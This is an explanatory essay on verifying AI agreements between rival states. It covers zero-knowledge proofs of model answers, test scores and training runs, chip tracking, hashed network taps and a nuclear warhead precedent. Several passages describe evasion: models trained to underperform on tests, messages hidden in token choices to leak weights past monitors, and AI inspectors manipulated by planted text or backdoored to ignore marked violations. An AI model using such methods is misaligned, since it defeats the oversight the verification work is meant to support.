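Even a perfect protocol reveals its answer, and several answers together can reveal the secret. Suppose A's score is a whole number from 0 to 1023, and B may ask whether it is above any number B chooses. B starts with 511, and each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions determine the score exactly.

The parity test is hardly safer if B can enter any score. With a margin of 100, each run shows B whether A's score lies in a window of 201 values. B can move the window along the scale until the answer is "close", then shift it to find the edge, learning the exact score in at most twelve runs. This can happen even if every run works correctly, because the protocol guarantees only that each run reveals nothing beyond the agreed answer.

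Commitments solve most of this problem. If each side commits to one score per period and every run has to use it, repeating the comparison gives the same answer. The answer itself still reveals some information. If B has 500 and the result is "close", B knows that A has between 400 and 600. A margin of 10 instead of 100 would be more reassuring, but it would also reveal A's score to within 10 points.

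Repeating the test reveals more. Suppose B has risen to 580 by the next check and the two sides pass again. A's score must now be between 480 and 680, and if B has reason to think that A has stood still, it can narrow the range to between 480 and 600. More frequent checks leave less time for a dangerous lead to develop unseen, but they reveal more about both sides. The rivals could reveal less by adding random errors to results near the margin, but a pass would then no longer guarantee that the gap was within the margin.

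### Who learns the answer first

In the game with the boxes, B reads the note before A hears anything. B could read "not close" and hang up. A would be suspicious, but B could plausibly blame a dropped connection.

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties who don't trust each other cannot toss a perfectly fair coin over a communication line. In any protocol, one of them can influence the result by quitting at the right moment. Adding more rounds reduces this influence but does not remove it.

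The parity test has the same flaw. On a scale from 0 to 9 with a margin of 2, suppose each side enters either 2 or 7 at random. Every score on the scale is within 2 points of exactly one of those numbers, so the result is "close" half the time, even if one side cheats and enters something else. A perfectly fair parity test could therefore serve as a perfectly fair coin toss, which Cleve showed is impossible.

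This result does not apply to the simpler question of who is ahead. In *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (2008), Dov Gordon, Carmit Hazay, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell showed that two parties can compute some functions so that neither can learn the answer and deny it to the other. Yao's comparison is one of these functions, as long as the scale is fairly short, because the number of rounds grows with the number of possible scores. The rivals could use it to test whether A is more than 100 points ahead, and then whether B is. After each answer, both would know the same amount. The drawback is that a failed test would show who was in the lead. A parity test does not directly reveal this, though a party with a very high score could usually guess.

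Another approach is to lock the answer with a long key and have the two sides release the key to each other a digit at a time. Whoever quits is at most one digit ahead and has to find the rest by trial and error. But this is fair only if both have similar computing power. A rival with 10,000 times as much could stop when it needs only an hour to find the remaining digits, while the other side would need more than a year.

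Between states, the simplest remedy is probably to treat a walkout as a failed test, or to make the party that walks out forfeit a deposit. B would still learn the result a few minutes before A, but that is dangerous only if B could do something decisive in that time. Unfairness therefore looks like the least serious of the limits described here.

### When the prover is the better mathematician

A proof has statistical soundness if even a prover with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. Many practical proofs offer only computational soundness, which means that false proofs that would pass the check exist, but nobody knows how to find one in a reasonable time.

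The difference rarely matters for a payment company, but it matters here because the suspected prover may have the strongest reasoning system in the world. Its hidden lead may include a secret way of breaking cryptography, which would make it the party best able to fake a pass.

Schnorr's example already depends on limits to what the prover can compute. With numbers this small, anyone can find the secret 7 by trying all eleven powers of 2, so knowing it proves nothing. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method could find the secret on today's computers, but a prover with a better method could compute any secret it wanted from the public value.

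The same weakness is easy to see in commitments. In a scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991, A could commit to a score of 4 with the random number 3 by computing 2^4 × 3^3, which is 18 modulo 23. But 2^9 × 3^1 is also 18 modulo 23, so the same commitment could contain a score of 9. Every score from 0 to 10 gives 18 with some random number, so B can't learn the score from the commitment even with unlimited computing power. A is bound to the 4 only as long as it can't work out that 3 is the eighth power of 2 modulo 23. Once it knows that, it can open the commitment to any score.

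Other commitments fit only one score. No prover can change that score, but a verifier with enough computing power can find it. No commitment can be safe from both a prover and a verifier with unlimited computing power, because hiding the score from such a verifier requires that several scores fit, and the prover could then switch between them.

The rivals therefore have to choose between risking a forged proof and risking a leaked secret. A forger needs a working method by the time of the check, whereas a spy can store the messages and wait for one. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later. For a parity test, it still seems better to insist on statistical soundness and accept that the score may leak one day, because a ten-year-old AI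 score would be of little use, while a forged pass could lead to a country losing its independence. The choice is harder if the commitments also cover a model's weights or a training method that is still in use.

Another practical drawback of statistical soundness is the length of the proofs. Complexity theorists have good reason to believe that statistically sound proofs about a large secret can't, in general, be much shorter than the secret. By contrast, the proof that Google published is a few hundred bytes long, although the hidden circuit may contain up to 17 million operations. Long proofs are a serious problem for a blockchain, which has to store them on many computers, but two governments could presumably handle them.

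Google's short proof has two further weak points. It uses Groth16, a proof system based on elliptic curves, so a powerful enough quantum computer could forge it, as Chippr Robotics' *The Quantum Threat to Cryptocurrency is Closer Than You Think* points out. Groth16 also needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret random numbers and then destroys them. zkSecurity warns that anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, and describes two projects in which the setup went badly wrong. Rivals could each contribute a share of the randomness. A forger would then need both shares, so each side would only have to trust itself to destroy its own.

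### What AI has done to cryptography in 2026

Until recently, AI that could break cryptography was speculative. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. According to Anthropic, the model did most of the work by itself, at a cost of about $100,000 per result.

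On November 30 the company released four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main new encryption standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one gives new ways for a quantum computer to attack those standards, but that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice methods.

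More serious news came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself. They don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government promptly and are keeping the methods secret. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report, the flaw concerns elliptic curves. Its severity is unclear, and one source believed that it affected only a weaker version.

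There is no sign that anyone has used these weaknesses to forge a zero-knowledge proof, and the curves used in such proofs may not be among those affected. But two American companies and their government know of mathematical weaknesses that they have not shown to anyone in Beijing, which is very close to the situation a verifier should fear. If the United States now offered China a proof based on elliptic curves, Chinese cryptographers could check every line and still not know whether it was forged.

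Proofs based on newer mathematics avoid the known problem, but they may have others that nobody has found yet. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argues that public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a key, depends on shaky assumptions that AI mathematicians might overturn. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), was more hopeful in July. He thought AI had become good at code-breaking at the best possible time, while the world was still choosing its new standards, and that the methods that survived would deserve more confidence. His optimism would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on, or if the world turned out to be "Minicrypt", where secure public-key encryption is impossible.

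Minicrypt is theorists' name for a world in which hash functions are secure but public-key encryption is impossible. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs would still work there, because cryptographers can build both from hash functions alone, including commitments that no prover can break. As far as anyone knows, oblivious transfer would be impossible, and without it the two rivals could not compare their scores privately. Each could still prove that its own score was below a fixed ceiling.

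## Can the training and abilities of a large AI system be proved this way?

A committed score is of little use to B unless B knows that it came from a real test of a real AI system. A could try to prove that a particular model gave a particular answer, that the model got a particular score on a test, or that the model came from a training run that used a stated amount of computing. Engineers can now prove that a large model gave a particular answer, and proving a score mostly means proving many answers. Nobody has yet proved the whole training run of a large language model.

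### How a neural network becomes a set of equations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It predicts each new token by combining the earlier tokens with its weights in billions of multiplications and additions. A has to show that it did this arithmetic correctly without revealing the weights to B.

A first commits to the weights by hashing them in small blocks, then hashing the results together in pairs until a single hash, called the Merkle root, remains. The root commits A to every weight, and A can later show that a block is part of the commitment by supplying a short list of hashes.

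A then writes each step of the calculation as an equation, which cryptographers call a constraint. Suppose one of the model's artificial neurons has the weights 3 and −2 and receives the inputs 4 and 5. Its sum is 3 × 4 − 2 × 5 = 2. A commits to all five numbers and proves, without revealing them, that they satisfy the equation.

Some steps are not sums or products. In many networks, for example, a neuron passes on a positive number unchanged but replaces a negative number with zero. Proof systems can handle such steps with a public lookup table that lists every allowed input with its correct output. Here A would prove that the pair (2, 2) is in the table. The table also contains (−7, 0) but not (−7, 5), so A could not pass off 5 as the result for −7.

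Checking the equations one at a time would take B as much work as running the model, but random checks are much quicker. Suppose A claims to have multiplied two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. B could instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, multiply the second matrix by it, and then multiply the first matrix by the result. B would then multiply A's claimed product by the same list and check that the two answers match. This takes three million multiplications in total, and a wrong product almost never passes. Proof systems use a related method, called sumcheck, on numbers that stay hidden inside commitments. With the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, A can generate the random choices itself and send B a single file.

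As in Schnorr's protocol, the arithmetic is modulo a prime number. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system whose prime is about 2.1 billion. A larger sum would wrap around, and a cheat could then change a number by exactly the prime and still satisfy the equation. The system therefore has to keep every sum in the model below the prime.

AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a few significant digits. Most proof systems first convert the model to whole numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different model from the one A usually runs. Solberg found that the converted copy of one model predicted the same next token as the original only 86% of the time. The converted copies of two newer models, though, scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests, which is close enough for a parity test that allows a wide margin. In *FlashProve-Next*,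 Song (2026) is trying to avoid the conversion by proving ordinary floating-point answers, but the reported computing time of 450 seconds was for a very small model.

### Proving an answer

In 2024 the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove what a model with 13 billion parameters computed over 2,048 tokens. (Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size.) Two systems from November 2026, Solberg's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds. The figures below come from Solberg and from Pogorelec (2026),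 in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for any one token | 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time on one processor | 223 seconds for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of proof | 19 MB per prompt | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
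| Slowdown against ordinary running | 72–94 times | 50 times, or about 90 against faster software |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Output checked | One token per prompt by default | Every token of the reply |

Neither system yet offers everything that rivals would need. FlashProve's default proof confirms only the token that follows a 1,024-token passage. An optional setting checks every token of a saved reply, but the standard is looser than requiring each to be the model's first choice. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stops, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, and B could reconstruct all the weights from about 19,000 proofs. Sable's guarantee also depends on the weights lying within an agreed range. Anyone can check this for an open model, but for a secret one A would need to supply an extra proof, which Solberg has described but not built.

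No known obstacle prevents one system from both hiding the weights and checking every token, but the software would need careful study before a government relied on it. Anthropic's team wrote FlashProve's main guarantees as computer-checkable proofs, but Pogorelec reports that the team warned the paper, the formal protocol and the running program may not match exactly. A mismatch had already caused problems in Google's checking program.

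### Proving a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching proofs to published test results, so that readers would not have to trust the developer. Its demonstrations used small networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) described a version for language models. The auditor announces what it will measure, and the trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts. The trainer then runs the model on those texts and proves the result.

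Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, but they added up the times for separate parts of the calculation rather than producing one complete proof. Published times in this field often require similar caution. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, gives only projected times even for a model as small as GPT-2.

The result can be a model's loss on texts the auditor chose. Pachocki's proposed limits would require something close to this. A could also keep the result hidden in a commitment and use it in the private comparison with B.

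The order of the steps stops a trainer from training the model on the questions to make it look better. But in a parity test, a dishonest party wants to look weak. The order also stops A from switching to a weaker model after seeing the questions, but A could still commit to a model it had already trained to do badly.

Sable's measurements allow a rough estimate of the cost of proving a demanding evaluation. Sable took 397.5 seconds for 16,384 tokens, and about half of that work was attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all the earlier ones. The work for attention grows with the square of the length, and the rest grows in proportion to the length. Suppose the test has 1,000 attempts at tasks eight times as long, or 131,072 tokens each. One attempt would take 64 × 199 seconds for attention and 8 × 199 seconds for the rest, about four hours on one processor. For a model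 ten times as large, 40 hours is a cautious estimate. The whole test would need 40,000 processor-hours, or 40 hours on 1,000 processors. It would cost about $100,000 at the rental price Solberg uses, $2.50 an hour.

Some tests would cost much more. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy network had a median cost of $168 each. If proving a computation costs 50 to 95 times as much as running it, proving one attack would cost about $8,000 to $16,000. Proving a hundred would still cost less than $2 million, which is very little for a government that fears losing a war.

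These estimates assume that someone solves the remaining engineering problems. Sable ran out of memory at 32,768 tokens, so long attempts would have to be divided among several processors. Special chips might make proving cheaper, although *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that speeding up one operation helps only in proportion to its share of the total. Secure hardware or a rerun by an outside party would be cheaper still, but the first would require B to trust the hardware's maker, and the second would require A to hand over the weights.

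Hacking tests add a further difficulty, because their results depend on the target network's responses as well as the model's actions. The proof shows that the model's commands followed from the responses it received, but not that those responses were genuine. If A runs the network, it can make the attack fail. If B runs it, B sees every command and may learn new methods of attack from A's model. A and B could in principle also prove the behavior of the whole simulated network, but this would take much more computation. Proofs of scores therefore suit written questions much better than the practical tests that are most informative about dangerous abilities.

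### Proving a training run

Training consists of a very large number of similar steps. In each one, the model processes a batch of text, a backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the model's errors, and a program called an optimizer adjusts the weights. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a proof about the finished model has to connect all the steps.

Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image-recognition network. *VeriLoRA* (2025) handled language models with 13 billion parameters at about 250 seconds a step, but only for a light form of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such proofs to a committed dataset and a set of rules, so that the trainer can't use forbidden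 data or skip updates unnoticed. The broader goal of attaching proofs to every stage of a model's life, from preparing the data to daily use, is called ZKMLOps.

Pretraining a frontier model is a far bigger task. Two studies of how governments could verify AI agreements judged these proofs promising but impractical at that scale. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit wrote that the available techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" such as long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They also expected that the trainer would be unable to keep the model's design secret.

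Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, probably cost around $100 million to train. At Baker's rate, a proof of that run would have cost $50 trillion. Even if proving training were only as slow as proving answers is with FlashProve and Sable, which nobody has shown, the proof would have cost roughly $5 billion to $9 billion.

### Spot checks during a frontier run

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that the cost is so high because earlier systems try to prove everything. They would have the trainer leave fingerprints of the whole run and then prove only the parts that an auditor picks at random. Their design is a blueprint that nobody has built. It has four main steps:

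1. Before the run, the trainer commits to an exact description of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the trainer proves that it carried out one complete training step on them.
2. During the run, the trainer publishes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer of the model at every step. It links these records in a chain, so that it can't rewrite an earlier one later.
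3. Devices under the auditor's control watch the traffic between the trainer's machines and publish hashes of it.
4. The auditor picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The trainer reruns that step and proves that the numbers match the published records and that the arithmetic is correct, without showing the numbers to the auditor.

Without the traffic records, all the evidence would come from the trainer, who could invent a consistent history for a run that never took place. The proofs also keep a running total of the computing used, and fail if the total exceeds a limit the trainer declared at the start. The auditor learns this total without learning the model's design.

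The trainer proves the floating-point arithmetic that its processors actually performed. Rounding makes this awkward because the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the processor adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Such differences would soon make a rerun of the training diverge from the original, so the trainer would have to make its processors add in a fixed order. The proof system splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, and uses about 90 constraints to check that one multiplication and addition followed the rounding rules.

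Spot checks are good at finding widespread errors. If at least 1% of the numbers are wrong, a check of 4,605 random ones will miss them all only about once in 10^20 attempts. If one number in a million is wrong, the same check finds an error less than 0.5% of the time. Missing such rare errors matters little for a claim about total computing, because nobody could hide much extra training in so few numbers. It would matter more for a claim that nobody had tampered with the model at all, since every later step could correctly build on one false number.

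Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training, plus a fraction of a percent for the proofs. This does not contradict the figure from Baker and colleagues, which was for proving every operation. Sampling is a plausible answer to the objection about cost, and keeping the description of the procedure inside a commitment answers the objection about the model's design.

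The estimate is less certain. Most of the overhead comes from doing the calculations in a fixed order, and they estimate this part from a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors. One operation in the backward pass takes 23% to 82% longer, depending on the length of the text. They consider a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass the riskiest part of the plan, and write that nobody has demonstrated one for a network with even a million parameters. VeriLoRA and an earlier system called zkDL seem to have done this with whole-number arithmetic, so the statement is probably true only for floating-point arithmetic.

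The devices that watch the traffic are a more serious problem between enemies. A would have to let B install equipment in its most secret data centers, on cables that carry parts of the model, and trust that only hashes came out. This brings back much of the inspection problem that zero-knowledge proofs were meant to solve. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a version that uses special network cards already present in many clusters, but they expect it to be weaker against an opponent who can tamper with the cards' software or supply chain, as a state can.

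The design also covers only pretraining at a single site, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, which use a small part of their weights at a time. Nor does it handle the increasingly important later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which is shorter than the six to ten years for custom chips but still long at the present pace of AI. For now, Shavit and Baker's judgment that these proofs are impractical for frontier training still holds, though cost is no longer the only reason.

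### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof of a test score can't show that the test was well chosen. B may want to pick the questions itself, but A sees them when it runs the model, so B needs new ones every time. A may also learn from B's choices which weapons or weaknesses worry B most. If the two sides agree on the questions in advance, A has time to train a model to fail them.

The proof also covers only the instructions, tools and limits that A used in the test, so it gives no upper bound on what the model can do. Proofs of fine-tuning could help. B could ask A to train the model briefly on examples of the tested skill, prove that it did so, and then prove the new score. A model that had been deliberately underperforming might do much better after this training. If it did not, B would know only that this particular training had failed to bring out more ability. At VeriLoRA's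 speed, proving 1,000 training steps for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 69 hours on one processor.

Proofs of training could also rule out some kinds of deception, for example by showing that a declared run contained no reinforcement learning. They would be much less useful for showing that the run had not taught the model to underperform, because someone would first have to define what such training looks like.

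Finally, the model that A tests may not be the one it uses. FlashProve was designed partly for this problem. It lets an evaluator check whether the commitment behind a public service's answers matches the commitment behind the model that was tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. A regulator could require a proof with every answer that a company sells. But A will not send B proofs for the answers that its generals and weapons designers receive. They could be using a stronger model that A never committed to, and every proof that B received would still be valid.

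## How would a rival know that nothing is being hidden?

A proof about a declared model doesn't cover a hidden one, so B has to check what A declares and also rule out anything A has left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits each of these tasks in two. To check declared work, B has to establish that A did what it reported and that the work was within the rules. To rule out undeclared work, B has to find any secret jobs in the data centers it knows about and any data centers it doesn't know about. A cheat will target the weakest of these four checks, so strengthening the others does little good. Zero-knowledge proofs mainly strengthen the checks on declared work.

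### Finding the chips

B can't count models, because anyone who has one can copy it onto a few disks, so most proposals would have B count AI chips instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends tracking chips from the factory onward rather than searching for secret data centers. A secret data center may be hard to spot, and new training methods allow many small sites to work as one. The chip supply chain, by contrast, runs through only a few companies. Inspectors could register new chips at the factory, count the ones already in data centers, and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, so it could begin as soon as governments let the inspectors in.

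Servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. A reply within 10 milliseconds would mean that the chip was at most about 1,500 kilometers from that server, because no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies could answer from a different place.

The chip register would have to be nearly complete. Kaplan reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so about 32,000 of them could do 10^26 operations in three months. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. A country that hid about 2% of one year's shipments could therefore secretly complete a training run of that size, and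 better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips it would need. Chips sold before the register began are a particular problem because inspectors would have to trace them afterwards.

Satellite images, electricity use and suppliers' records might reveal a hidden data center, but Baker and colleagues treat these only as supporting evidence. A state could build one underground or underwater, or spread its chips over many ordinary buildings.

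People may be harder to hide. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Any one of them could become a whistleblower, contradict a colleague in an interview, or talk to a foreign spy. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing, interviews and spying the quickest methods to set up, but aren't sure how well they would work. A state could restrict a secret project to a small, carefully vetted team, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the research.

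The search for hidden data centers is probably the weakest of the four checks. Much of the recent engineering work covers only data centers that both sides already know about.

### Watching a known data center

B could rely on security features inside A's chips. With confidential computing, a chip runs only a program that both sides have approved. A's model and B's test arrive encrypted, only that program can decrypt them, and the chip signs a statement of what it ran. The UK's AISI has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

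Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the rivals were the United States and China, China would also have to rely on American chips for evidence of American conduct, because American companies design most of the leading chips.

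Power meters and other sensors outside the chips avoid some of these problems. B would estimate the total work from the electricity used and check that A's declared jobs account for nearly all of it. But the estimate is rough. In a data center with 100,000 chips, a 5% margin of error could let 5,000 chips work unnoticed. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale AI, so 5,000 hidden chips could be a serious violation.

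Network taps copy the data passing through a cable. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the German stock exchange already uses them to monitor trading. Taps give B much more detail than a power meter does, so B needs a way to use that detail without seeing A's secrets.

### Hashing everything and re-running a sample

The fullest answer so far is a working draft from MIRI, in which Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system for two hostile states. Nobody has built all of it. In outline it works like this:

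1. Every cable that connects a group of A's machines to the outside world runs through a tap. The tap hashes all the traffic, in both directions, and sends B only the hashes. A receives a copy of everything the tap sends, and repeats the hashing to make sure that nothing else is leaving.
2. A stores the traffic itself. It also keeps a list of the jobs that produced it and the details needed to repeat each one, such as the model's weights and the software versions.
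3. B picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice in through a one-way link.
4. A delivers the matching data to a sealed room inside its own data center. The room contains at least three sets of computers: one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set checks the data against the hashes, runs the job again, compares the results and looks for violations of the rules.
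5. If the three sets agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see it. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The hashes are cryptographic commitments, so A can't invent a more innocent history after B has chosen. If A can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check.

The design avoids any chip that both sides would have to trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any components, and the change would probably not be visible even under an electron microscope. So each side trusts only its own processors, and the two sides share only simple optical parts. For example, a splitter that sends the same light to both sides can be made of two glass fibers fused together, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

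B will still need fast AI chips to repeat A's jobs, and it may not trust those chips either. Cankaya's solution is to give the chips the inputs but never the answers A claimed, and to have a small, trusted device compare their results with A's. That way, a sabotaged chip can't simply return A's claimed answer.

A could still hide messages in its ordinary traffic. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and A could use those choices as a code. Repeating the job exposes most of this, but tiny rounding differences between machines let some of it go undetected. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) puts the remainder at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less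 than three days. Making the repetition exact would close this gap, which Cankaya believes is possible if A records a few more details about each job.

Much smaller leaks would be harder to stop. A could send out about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures in the middle of answers. That is far too little to steal a model, but enough to send the coordinates of a dozen submarines. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that guarding against a secret calculation with a very short result would take other defenses, such as checks on how much computing the chips are doing.

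### What 300 random checks can show

Sampling reduces the work of checking. If 1% of jobs break the rules, a random check misses them 99% of the time. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so B catches at least one violation about 95% of the time. If the cheating continues for a second day and B makes another 300 checks, the chance of catching it rises to 99.8%. These probabilities hardly depend on the size of the data center.

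A smaller violation is much harder to catch. If one job in a thousand breaks the rules, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of catching a bad job, and B would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

The 95% figure also assumes that the check detects every violation in the jobs B picks. If it detects only half of them, the chance falls to 78%. The figure also depends on every job being equally likely to be picked, and on A being unable to predict or influence B's picks. Most importantly, it assumes that all of A's jobs are in the pool. B can't pick a job that runs in a hidden data center, however many checks B makes.

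The 1% refers to the number of jobs, which may be a poor guide to their importance. A secret training run could be one job among a million, and 300 checks would find it 0.03% of the time. B should therefore sample jobs in proportion to the computing each used. A training run that used 1% of the computing would then have the same 95% chance of detection.

Honest jobs can also fail a check. If one in 10,000 fails to repeat correctly, 300 checks a day will produce about 11 false alarms a year. If B treats each as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but if B accepts every excuse, A can present real violations as glitches. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations, but leaves the details open.

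### An inspector that gives only a verdict

A computer can easily check whether a model is on an approved list. It is much harder to decide whether a long technical conversation amounts to planning a cyberattack. A human expert could judge that, but would learn A's secrets in the process.

An AI inspector could read the same material inside the sealed room, report only a verdict, and then have its memory wiped. Cankaya describes an early version, Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so at 300 answers a day, copying a one-terabyte model through them would take more than 30 million years.

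Conveying an idea takes much less information than copying a model, though. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish between a million possibilities, which might be enough to identify the trick behind a new training method. A would therefore want to approve the questions as well as limit the answers. But the more A knows about the inspection, the more easily it can prepare. If A has a copy of the inspector, it can privately test ways of hiding things until one works, or plant text in its files that manipulates the inspector's judgment.

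Both sides would also have to trust the AI inspector. The country that trained it might have taught it to ignore violations marked with a secret signal, and nobody has a reliable way to find such a backdoor. Each side could supply its own inspector, but even inspectors without backdoors will sometimes disagree about difficult cases. AI inspectors look useful for flagging jobs for closer review, but they are much less suitable as the sole judge of whether a nuclear power has cheated.

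### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. If a country offers to dismantle warheads under a treaty, the other side wants to know that the warheads are real, but an ordinary scan would reveal their design. Engineers tried to build machines that would scan a warhead and display only "valid" or "invalid". But the owner could have rigged the electronics to pass a fake, or the inspector could have rigged them to record the scan.

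In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge check that never records the secret. It sends neutrons through a nuclear warhead into a row of detectors. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used glass tubes of gel as detectors. The gel contains tiny droplets, some of which turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes use no electronics, and anyone can count the bubbles afterwards.

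A detector might collect 1,200 bubbles when nothing is in the way and 700 when it stands behind a certain part of a real warhead. Before the inspection, the owner privately preloads that detector with 500 bubbles, so a real warhead brings the total to 1,200. The owner preloads every other detector in the same way, so a real warhead gives about 1,200 everywhere. These counts, including their random variation, are the same as detectors with no preload would show if no warhead were there, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

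The owner could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspection includes a reference warhead that the inspector has good reason to think is real, such as one the inspector chose from a missile in active service. The owner prepares one set of detectors for each item, and the inspector then decides at random which set goes with which item. If nine of ten items are fakes and the owner has preloaded nine sets to match them, everything matches only if the inspector happens to assign the one honest set to the reference warhead, which has a one in ten chance. If a mismatch also has a 10% chance of passing unnoticed, the owner gets away with cheating 19% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). Three independent rounds would bring this below 1%. A cheating owner also loses some secrecy, because a mismatch leaves a partial image of the object on the detectors.

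Philippe and colleagues tested the idea at Princeton with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminum under a metal hood. They put seven detectors in a row behind the cubes and ran each test ten times. When the cubes matched the reference, the counts looked like those from an empty room. The detectors easily exposed a mirror-image arrangement, an extra steel cube and a missing one. Chance alone would produce such results less than one time in a quadrillion. Replacing one steel cube with aluminum was harder to detect. A matching item would look that suspicious about once in 77 tests, so Philippe and colleagues recommended a stricter criterion or more repetitions.

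The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a different method, which hides the design behind a physical filter and takes less than an hour. The method is meant for the plutonium parts of a dismantled weapon, and inspectors could still learn the combined mass and composition of the part and the filter. No treaty uses either method.

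### What carries over to AI

Random choice works almost the same way for AI as for warheads. The warhead's owner has to prepare the detectors before knowing where each will go, just as A has to commit to its traffic before knowing which jobs B will pick. The inspectors also choose which of the owner's detectors to use, and can take the others home to examine. Rivals could do the same with network taps.

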